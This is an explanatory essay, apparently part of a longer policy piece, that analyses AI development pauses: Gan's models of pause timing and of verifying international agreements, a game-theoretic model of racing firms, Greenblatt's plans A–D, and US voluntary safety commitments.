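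Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan derived a figure for it from the AI Futures Project's drop from 75% to 40%, so the model can't be used to confirm that drop. If half of what researchers learn from weaker AI models no longer applies to the strongest ones, the year-long plan needs research to be more productive than Gan assumes. If safety research achieved nothing, the compute floors would raise the risk by about five percentage points, because people would live with dangerous AI models for longer.

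In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause does the most good at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Amodei and the AI Futures Project instead expect a pause to be most valuable late in development, because researchers can learn more from better models. Gan finds a clear benefit from waiting only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early lessons also become less useful. Even then, the best-timed pause leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate one. After about month 17, a pause makes things worse, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains for the pause to make safer.

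Gan's model starts with AI that can already automate coding, so even an early pause in the model would come later than today. The model therefore doesn't contradict Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little.

### When rivals slow down by themselves

Companies might slow down without government intervention if a disaster would ruin them all. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down.

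Each firm can advance its AI at any speed from 0 to 1 and change that speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed $g$, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate $\beta$ as its rival's improves, with $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$. The risk of racing, expressed as a constant rate, is $\lambda$.

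| Risk of racing | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| $\lambda$ below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | They race |
| $\lambda$ between the two limits | They race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| $\lambda$ above $(1-g)\alpha$ | They can pace, and racing whatever happens no longer makes sense |

A racing firm moves faster than safety by $1-g$. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ than if both keep pace with safety. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, $(1-g)\alpha$, so it would slow down only at a higher risk. With $g$ at 0.5, $\alpha$ at 2 and $\beta$ at 1, the risk must exceed 0.5 for both firms to benefit from slowing down together, and 1 for a firm to benefit from slowing down alone. At a risk of 0.9, both firms would be better off slowing down together, but neither would slow down if it expected its rival to keep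 racing.

When the firms do pace their development, the leader may give up its whole lead. If its AI isn't too far beyond what is safe, the leader holds back until the follower catches up, and then both advance at the rate that safety improves. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's wish for an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its internal models for six months and $g$ is 0.5, it can gain three months of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. Embedded evaluators could reduce the temptation to do this, but only if they told rivals how capable the hidden models were as well as whether they were safe.

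The model counts only harm to the firms themselves, so real managers who care about other people might slow down sooner. It also has only two firms, while at least four American companies are closely matched. Firms also act on the risk they believe in, so a manager who agreed with Giansiracusa would assume a low $\lambda$ and race, however high the true risk was.

### Will the leader slow down?

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, calls this strategy "burning a lead". It is attractive because one careful developer can do it alone. But the developer has only as much time as its lead provides, which may not be much if everyone races to gain a lead to burn.

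In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorted plans for reducing the risk of misalignment by how much political will they need:

- **Plan A** relies on a strong international agreement, which might allow a slowdown of about ten years.
- **Plan B** relies on a US government that makes lengthening the American lead a top priority, which might free one to three years for safety.
- **Plan C** relies on a leading company that spends most of its own lead of two to nine months.
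- **Plan D** is for a company that won't do so, where a few dozen concerned employees at most do what they can.

Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait put it somewhere between Plans C and D. It has given up some time, but far less than the several months Plan C involves.

It may not be able to give up much more, because its American competitors are so close. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have all said they support pacing. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. These statements suggest that many people in the industry would accept a common limit, but they don't show that any company would slow down first.

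A law would mean that nobody had to go first. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones, and he argues that a company risking everyone's life should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those nuclear plants and airlines make today.

So far the US government has relied on voluntary commitments. President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, and Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Neither measure limits how fast a company can develop AI. The auditors could later help enforce a limit, but an administration that seeks dominance in AI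 may prefer to use the lead to pursue dominance.

### A year alone or several years together

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most, while an international agreement could extend that to years or even decades. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan estimates what the extra time might be worth, using the same assumptions as before.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
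|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

For the first year, China's participation makes little difference to the risk. An agreement matters because it lets the pause continue after the follower would otherwise have overtaken the leader. But these figures again assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower goes on to build equally capable AI with its weaker safety methods, a 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79%. The length of the pause would then matter less than what the leader does with its AI afterwards and whether the follower adopts the leader's safety methods.

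Whether two rivals would agree to slow down depends on what each prefers when the other holds back. In an example from Carlsmith, the risk of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Say the first country values a world it leads at 1, a compromise at $v$, and extinction at 0. If its rival waits, it gets 0.5 by rushing and $0.9v$ by waiting, so it should wait if $v$ is above about 0.56. If its rival rushes, it does better to rush too. Each country's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, so a government that says China will never slow down may make China less likely to do so. The example doesn't apply if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because that government will rush whatever its rival does.

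An agreement would also have to hold despite the temptation to cheat. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips, and developers train models only in audited data centres. Gan judges such an agreement by whether the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country less than it gains by cooperating. As the follower adds chips during the pause, it needs less time to catch up, so inspectors have to find cheating sooner, which makes monitoring more expensive.

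| Terms | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |

Gan chose the countries' payoffs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts, but they suggest that a five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips. The AI Futures Project also worries that unused computing power could drive a very fast race if the agreement collapsed, and a limit on chips would reduce that danger too.

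Chip controls can help sustain such an agreement by giving the leader more time to respond to cheating. At Gan's main monitoring cost, the agreement would never start if the follower had as much compute as the leader, even if the follower were six months behind. But chip controls can also weaken the agreement. A follower that expects to do badly in a race also expects a smaller share of power under the agreement, so it has less to lose by cheating. If it expects 45% of the control that AI brings instead of half, the agreement in Gan's main example fails after 10.8 months instead of 18.9.
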